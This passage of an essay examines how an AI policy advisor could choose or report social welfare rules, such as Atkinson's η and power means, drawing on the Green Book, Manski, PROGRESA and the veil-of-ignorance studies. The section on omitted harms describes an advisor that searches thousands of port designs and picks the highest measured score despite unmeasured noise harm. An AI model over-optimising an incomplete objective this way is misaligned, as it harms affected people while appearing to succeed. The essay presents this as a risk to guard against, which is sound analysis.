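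The Green Book's η of 1.3 comes close to such a rule, but most governments have set nothing so definite. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that the US Constitution directs Congress to provide for the general welfare but doesn't define the term, and that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has defined it since. Economists have relied on their own conjectures instead. Even a definite value of η leaves open how much extra priority the worse off should have.

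Official rules can also change quickly, as the American weights did, but an advisor can easily recalculate its results. A more serious problem is that an official rule can be unjust. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. An advisor can reasonably apply an official η that its own designers think is too low, but it is much harder to defend applying an official rule that counts a minority's well-being for less than everyone else's.

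### Learning the rule from past decisions

If a government has never stated a rule, its past choices may reveal one. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how many choices an algorithm would need to see. They assume that the official ranks options by a power mean,

M = (a₁u₁^p + a₂u₂^p + … + a_d u_d^p)^(1/p),

where u₁ to u_d are the utilities of d people, the weights a₁ to a_d add up to 1, and p is a number to be learned. (At p = 0 the formula becomes a product, u₁^a₁ × … × u_d^a_d.) At p = 1 this is the weighted average, which with equal weights gives the utilitarian ranking. Lower values of p give more priority to the worse off, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest utility in the group, as in maximin. With equal weights and well-being as the input, it ranks options just as an Atkinson function with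 γ = 1 − p does. If the input is income, learning p amounts to learning η, which is 1 − p.

In the three-household example, an official who chooses to do nothing rather than build the port must have an η above about 1.14. If they would accept the port if it brought the richest household £6,000 instead of £4,000, their η must also be below about 1.35. Further choices can narrow the range.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the weights are known, the number of choices needed to predict new ones reliably grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, d. Going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles the number of choices needed. The growth is this slow because p is the only unknown, and as p changes, the better option in any pair can switch only a limited number of times. If the algorithm has to learn the weights too, the number of choices grows with d × log d, so the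 same increase in people multiplies it by about 2,000. If each recorded choice has a probability ρ of being reversed, the number needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is four when a quarter of the choices are wrong.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm with utilities estimated for 18 people connected with an American food charity, including donors, volunteers and recipients. The options were hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. They simulated the decisions by picking a value of p and a set of weights and generating choices from them with some errors, then checked whether the algorithm could recover p and the weights. With enough data and few errors, its estimates of the weights were close, but its estimates of p were less stable when the true value was negative. This weakness matters because every η above 1, including the British one, corresponds to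 a negative p.

The method also requires everyone's utility in advance, on a scale with a meaningful zero. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the rules that each kind of interpersonal comparison allows, given some standard conditions. Someone who can compare only levels of well-being has to judge by the worst-off or the best-off person, while someone who can compare only gains and losses has to use the sum. The other power means require comparing ratios of well-being, so moving the zero point could lead an algorithm to learn a different p from the same decisions.

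Even a perfect algorithm would reproduce the flaws in the decisions it learns from. If a ministry has always favoured its supporters' districts, the algorithm will learn larger weights for those districts, and more data will only make it reproduce that favouritism more accurately. Forcing the weights to be equal across districts does not fully solve the problem, because if the favoured districts are rich, the algorithm may instead learn a low weight for the poor in general.

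Such favouritism can be hard to see. PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme, was more likely to enrol indigenous households than others. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, estimated how much each kind of household gained in consumption, child health and schooling, and worked out which weights would explain the programme's ranking of households. Indigenous households gained so much more that the ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7 per cent less weight than others. An advisor trained to imitate PROGRESA would inherit that lower weight while appearing to favour indigenous people. An auditor could use the same calculation to find the lower weight, which enrolment counts alone would not reveal.

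Political bargaining also affects revealed social preferences. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applied the inverse-optimum method to the tax plans of four parties in the 2002 election, from the socialists to the conservative liberals. All four gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. Their weights hardly differed from one another or from those implied by the existing tax system. Jacobs and colleagues think that electoral politics explains much of this pattern. No power mean with equal weights fits the pattern, because its weight on an extra euro must rise or fall steadily with income. An algorithm restricted to such power means would misdescribe the parties' preferences, and a more flexible one would learn to favour the middle class.

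### Asking the public

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about fairness directly, without the lobbying and compromise that shape real policies. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews several decades of these surveys, and the findings pose problems for both prioritarians and utilitarians.

In one set of questionnaires, Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel to compare lists of incomes, such as (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The second list takes one unit from the middle person and gives it to the second poorest. Prioritarians prefer the second list, and so do utilitarians with a positive η. Only 47 per cent agreed with this transfer principle when they saw it in numbers, and 33 per cent when they read it in words. Nearly all approved of moving money from the richest person to the poorest.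 Many seem to have disliked the first transfer because it left the poorest person further behind the next one up.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answer more than the respondent's values do. A Finnish survey by Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo described a tax on people with incomes above €3,300 a month to help those with less than €800, with part of the money lost in the transfer. A majority rejected the tax even when roughly half the money would reach the recipients, which implies a typical aversion to income inequality of less than 0.5. When the survey asked people to choose between two wage distributions, their answers implied an aversion above 3. Used as η, the first figure would put the port at the top of the advisor's ranking and the second at the bottom. The respondents may have been defending whatever the question presented as the current situation, or objecting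 to a tax on money that people had earned.

Differences in beliefs about the facts can also look like differences in values. In the 1990s East Germans appeared to want more redistribution than West Germans. Andreas Kuhn found that both groups wanted the same pay gaps, but East Germans thought the existing gaps were larger. An advisor that learned η from the demand for redistribution would have inferred a different η for each group.

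Support for the worse off is stronger in health. Almost all respondents reject a plain sum of healthy years, and most estimates of their aversion to health inequality fall between 1 and 10. One study estimated it at 29 when the less healthy people were also poorer.

Researchers have also tried to put people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Norman Frohlich and colleagues had groups of students discuss several principles before they knew their own pay. Of 27 groups, 25 chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed minimum, and hardly anyone wanted maximin. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger and McKee, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing their own position in the group. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, the researchers say that people most often wanted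 the assistant to help the worst off, even at some cost to the total. They also told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that political views made little difference to the choice.

These experiments show support for giving some priority to the worse off, but they don't cleanly separate that support from caution about risk. Jan Heufer and colleagues had 92 students divide money behind a veil and make similar choices about gambles that affected only themselves. For 51 of them, the two sets of choices did not detectably differ. Buchak would not see this overlap as a defect. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, she accepts Harsanyi's method of deriving ethics from choices behind the veil, but uses a different theory of rational risk-taking. She reaches a position between his and Rawls's, in which everyone's well-being counts but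 that of the relatively worse off counts more, much as in the rank-weighted rules described earlier.

Schokkaert and Tarroux think a government that ignores public opinion will struggle to carry out its policies, but they don't think a majority can make a principle right. On the evidence they review, a survey is a good way to discover that most people would object to a rule, but a poor way to choose η to one decimal place.

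### Adding up people's views about fairness

Manski would instead bring in public values by including people's views about fairness in the utilities that a utilitarian adds up. He thinks economists too often assume that people care only about themselves. Under his approach, each person's utility has a private part and a part that depends on how opportunities are distributed across the population.

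The effect can be dramatic, as a simplified version of one of his examples shows. A government can give free bus passes to at most 40 per cent of people, whom it picks at random. A pass raises its holder's private utility by 1, and the average person's dislike of unequal access is 2φ(1 − φ), where φ is the share of people with a pass. The average change in utility is

φ − 2φ(1 − φ),

which is −0.08 when φ is 0.4. The best policy is to give out no passes at all. If the government could reach 60 per cent of people, the change would be +0.12, and it should hand out as many as it can. The first result resembles levelling down, except that here the inequality itself lowers people's utility.

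An advisor would need to know how strongly people hold such views, but everyday behaviour won't reveal this. Manski proves that if one person's actions can't noticeably affect the overall distribution, and the private part of utility is separate from the rest, a rational person makes the same everyday choices whatever they think about fairness. He therefore recommends surveys with detailed hypothetical choices. Until those data exist, he suggests that economists try different assumptions about what the population values and report the best policy under each.

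Counting every preference about other people means counting spiteful ones too. Manski acknowledges that some people want more inequality, or want the government to discriminate against certain groups. Economists usually leave altruism and jealousy out of well-being so that nobody's share depends on how much their neighbours like them. This seems a good reason to exclude at least the hostile preferences.

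Better data would not remove the need for an ethical choice. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which examines how to train an AI system on feedback from several parties, treats learning what each party wants as a statistical task and combining their interests as a normative one. Manski's illustrations add up people's utilities, as a utilitarian would, but a prioritarian could use the same utilities and give more weight to the people who are worst off.

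### Letting the designers decide

Somebody has to notice when an official rule, a precedent or a survey result is unjust, and a designer who has studied the arguments may be well placed to do it. For example, a designer who insisted on anonymity would have refused to copy PROGRESA's lower weight for indigenous households. Designers also understand technical mistakes, such as choosing units that put zero well-being at £1 a year. They can't avoid responsibility altogether, because a model they leave alone will still have leanings.

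Scholars disagree about which rule is best supported. Adler has argued for prioritarianism and Greaves has defended Harsanyi, so a designer who sided with either would be imposing a contested view on people who never chose it. Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that the intuitions of a highly educated professor in the top tenth of incomes may be badly biased, and those of many software engineers could be too. One company's model might also advise dozens of governments, so a single mistake could spread much further than one ministry's would.

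A designer who aims for the middle ground instead may choose a rule that nobody holds. Neuman warns that one moderate answer can hide several groups whose values are incompatible. If half of a population favours an η of 0.5 and the other half an η of 2, an advisor that uses 1.25 follows neither group.

Some philosophers treat doubt about which ethical theory is right like doubt about facts. They would score each option under every theory, average the scores using the probability that each theory is right as its weight, and choose the option with the highest average. Suppose a designer thinks the unweighted total and equity weights with η = 1.4 are equally likely to be right. The table shows the average scores, measured first by what a pound is worth to the middle household and then by what it is worth to the richest.

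| Reference income | Port | Bus network |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | +£1,520 | +£1,391 |
| £90,000 | +£679 | +£5,563 |

The designer should choose the port under the first reference income and the buses under the second, because the higher reference income makes the equity-weighted scores count for more in the average. This method needs an exchange rate between the theories, which neither supplies.

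Minimising the largest possible regret, which Manski has studied as a way to plan under uncertainty, has the same problem. Regret is the shortfall from the best option under whichever theory is right. In the middle household's pounds, the largest possible regret is about £2,700 for the port and £3,000 for the buses, which favours the port. In the richest household's pounds, it is about £12,800 for the port and still £3,000 for the buses, which favours the buses.

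The designer could avoid exchange rates by following the most probable theory, or by letting each theory vote with a share equal to its probability. Both methods ignore how much is at stake, so a slight preference under a theory with a 51 per cent probability would outweigh a disaster under one with 49 per cent. None of these methods is reliable enough to build into an advisor and leave unchecked, though an official could use any of them to think through a hard case.

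### Reporting without choosing

Paul Samuelson held that economists could legitimately work out the consequences of value judgements they didn't share. An advisor could do the same and leave the judgement to ministers. The CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has done something similar since 1986. Before each national election, Dutch parties voluntarily send it their detailed plans, and it publishes the likely effects on public spending, the economy and the distribution of income. Voters and politicians decide which effects they prefer. Jacobs and colleagues report that politicians quote the CPB's figures in debates and that coalition talks start from its analyses.

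An advisor that reports the options can still rank some of them. *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a 2026 review, describes a method by Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic that first discards any policy if another could help one group without hurting the rest. This step removes none of the three options in the household example, because each is best for somebody or spares somebody a loss, but a stronger test can rule out more policies.

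An option's generalised Lorenz curve is the running total of incomes, added from lowest to highest. It gives the income of the poorest person, then the combined income of the poorest two, and so on. The economist Anthony Shorrocks proved in 1983 that if one option's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first option is better under every SWF that is symmetric (the anonymity requirement applied to incomes), increasing and strictly concave in income. If the curves cross, some of these SWFs favour one option and some the other.

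| Cumulative income (£ thousand) | Doing nothing | Bus network | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest household | 15.0 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| Poorest two | 45.0 | 46.1 | 44.5 |
| All three | 135.0 | 135.5 | 138.5 |

The buses beat doing nothing in every row. They produce the same distribution as two successive changes to current incomes. The first moves £600 from the richest household to the poorest, which utilitarianism with any positive η, prioritarianism and leximin all count as an improvement. The second gives the poorest household another £200 and the middle one £300, leaving no household worse off. Supporters of all three SWFs can therefore accept the buses over doing nothing. So can someone who uses the unweighted total, because the last row is higher too.

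The port's curve starts below the other two and ends above them, so it passes no such test. For these comparisons, the advisor can report the value of η at which a utilitarian's verdict switches.

| Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|
| Buses or nothing | buses, under every SWF of this kind |
| Port or buses | port only if η is below about 0.62 |
| Port or nothing | port only if η is below about 1.14 |

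The only welfare economics a minister needs to read this table is the meaning of η. The table also shows which disagreements about η matter. For example, someone who favours 1.3 and someone who favours 2 would choose the same policy here.

People sometimes reject a ranking on which SWFs agree. Stefan Traub and colleagues had students in Hannover rank 12 income distributions. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, the students' choices matched the generalised Lorenz test in 75 per cent of the relevant comparisons behind a veil of ignorance and 72 per cent when they acted as outside planners. The figure for simple transfers from richer to poorer was roughly 60 per cent. The generalised Lorenz test also assumes that households differ only in income, so the advisor would first have to adjust for any differences in household size.

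### Defaults, convenient rankings and single answers

A report with several rankings still has a default, because one of them comes first and busy readers may stop there. Somebody also chose which options and rules to include. Jacobs and colleagues cite a study that found the Dutch treat the CPB's figures as objective truth, although the figures depend on estimates of how people respond to taxes. It is probably best to put the official rule first wherever one exists, and to let the ministry, not the software company, decide what appears by default. An elected authority would then choose the headline figure, and the other results would show how much the ranking depends on that choice.

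Ministers might also pick whichever ranking suits them. The Green Book already gives them some room for this by requiring weighted and unweighted totals side by side. A government can limit it by choosing its main rule before it sees the results and by explaining any departure in public. Switching values also help because they show what a decision implies about η, which a lone recommendation would not. A minister who builds the port instead of the buses has acted as though η were below 0.62, and opponents can ask why, when the official value is 1.3. Suppose the same minister later turns down a project that favours the rich and is worthwhile at any η below 0.9. No single η is consistent with both decisions. The minister may have a good explanation, such as a benefit that the figures left out, but will have to give it.

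Some decisions need a single rule, preferably one that officials adopted before the cases arrived. An agency that ranks 10,000 applications for home insulation grants, for example, can't ask a minister to compare nearly 50 million pairs of applicants. The advisor can still recalculate the ranking for every η between, say, 1.0 and 1.6 and send a human reviewer only the applicants whose result changes. If nobody with authority has set a rule, the agency should obtain one before it automates anything, because otherwise the software's default setting would determine the outcome of thousands of cases.

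### When the objective leaves something out

If the analysis leaves out a harm, such as the noise from the port, comparing several SWFs won't reveal it, because it will be missing from all of them. Björkegren and colleagues illustrate how much an omission can matter. A policymaker who cared only about schooling should have directed PROGRESA towards richer households, while one who cared only about health should have favoured indigenous ones.

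The danger grows as the search becomes more powerful. Suppose each lorry an hour through the port brings a measured benefit of £10,000 a year, while the unmeasured noise does harm worth £1,000 times the square of the number of lorries.

| Lorries an hour | Measured benefit | Unmeasured harm | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £50,000 | £25,000 | +£25,000 |
| 10 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
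| 20 | £200,000 | £400,000 | −£200,000 |

A planner who compares a few conventional designs, each with three to seven lorries, will do reasonably well despite the omission, but an advisor that searches thousands of designs for the highest score will choose as many lorries as the road can carry.

Random errors cause a milder version of the problem. Even if estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the option with the best estimate has probably been overestimated. Suppose the options' true values and the errors in measuring them both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1 million. On average, the best-looking of 10 options will appear to be worth about £2.2 million more than the mean but will really be worth £1.1 million more. With 1,000 options, the figures are £4.6 million and £2.3 million. The wider search finds a better option, but it also roughly doubles the overestimate.

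An advisor can reduce these risks by marking down uncertain estimates, preferring options similar to ones that have worked before, and stating which effects it has not measured. Officials should be most suspicious of a design that scores far better than anything people have tried. Piloting such a design would be a better response than comparing it under more social welfare functions.

### Rights that no social welfare function contains

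An SWF leaves out rights, however good the data are. Suppose the cheapest lorry route goes straight through a family's home. Demolishing the home without a hearing or any payment would save £3 million, or £30 for each of 100,000 households on £30,000 a year. At η = 1, those savings are worth 100 units of utility. Losing 99 per cent of its income would lower the family's utility by only 4.6 units. A utilitarian sum would therefore favour the demolition almost regardless of what happened to the family, and giving moderate priority to the worse off would not normally change the answer.

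A proper utilitarian sum would include the fear that governments cause in everyone else when they seize homes. But the family's protection would then depend on whether other people find out, whereas a right protects the family directly. Gabriel includes support for citizens' rights among the standards that AI systems must meet, alongside attention to the worst off.

The simplest method is to remove forbidden options before ranking the rest. Manski recalls that Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz described one understanding of equal treatment this way, as a restriction on the means a government may use rather than a further benefit to weigh. The advisor could flag a possible breach and leave lawyers and courts to judge it. It should also report the cost of the restriction, because a legislature may want to know it. Here the cost is £3 million minus the expense of a hearing and fair payment.

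Limits of this kind have to be specific. A rule against imposing any risk of death would forbid both the port and the buses, since each puts vehicles on the road. The advisor can still use the SWF to weigh small risks if the rule forbids only a particular act, such as taking a home without a hearing.

Rights to equal treatment can also conflict. Suppose a drug cures 80 per cent of patients in one group and 40 per cent in another. If doctors treat half of each group, they cure 40 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. To cure 32 per cent of both, they would have to treat 40 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second. Manski cites a similar result by Jeff Dominitz about police searches for drugs. If crime rates differ between groups, the police can't equalise both the share of innocent people they detain and the share of guilty people they catch. An advisor told to treat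 groups equally should explain the conflict and ask which kind of equality the law requires.
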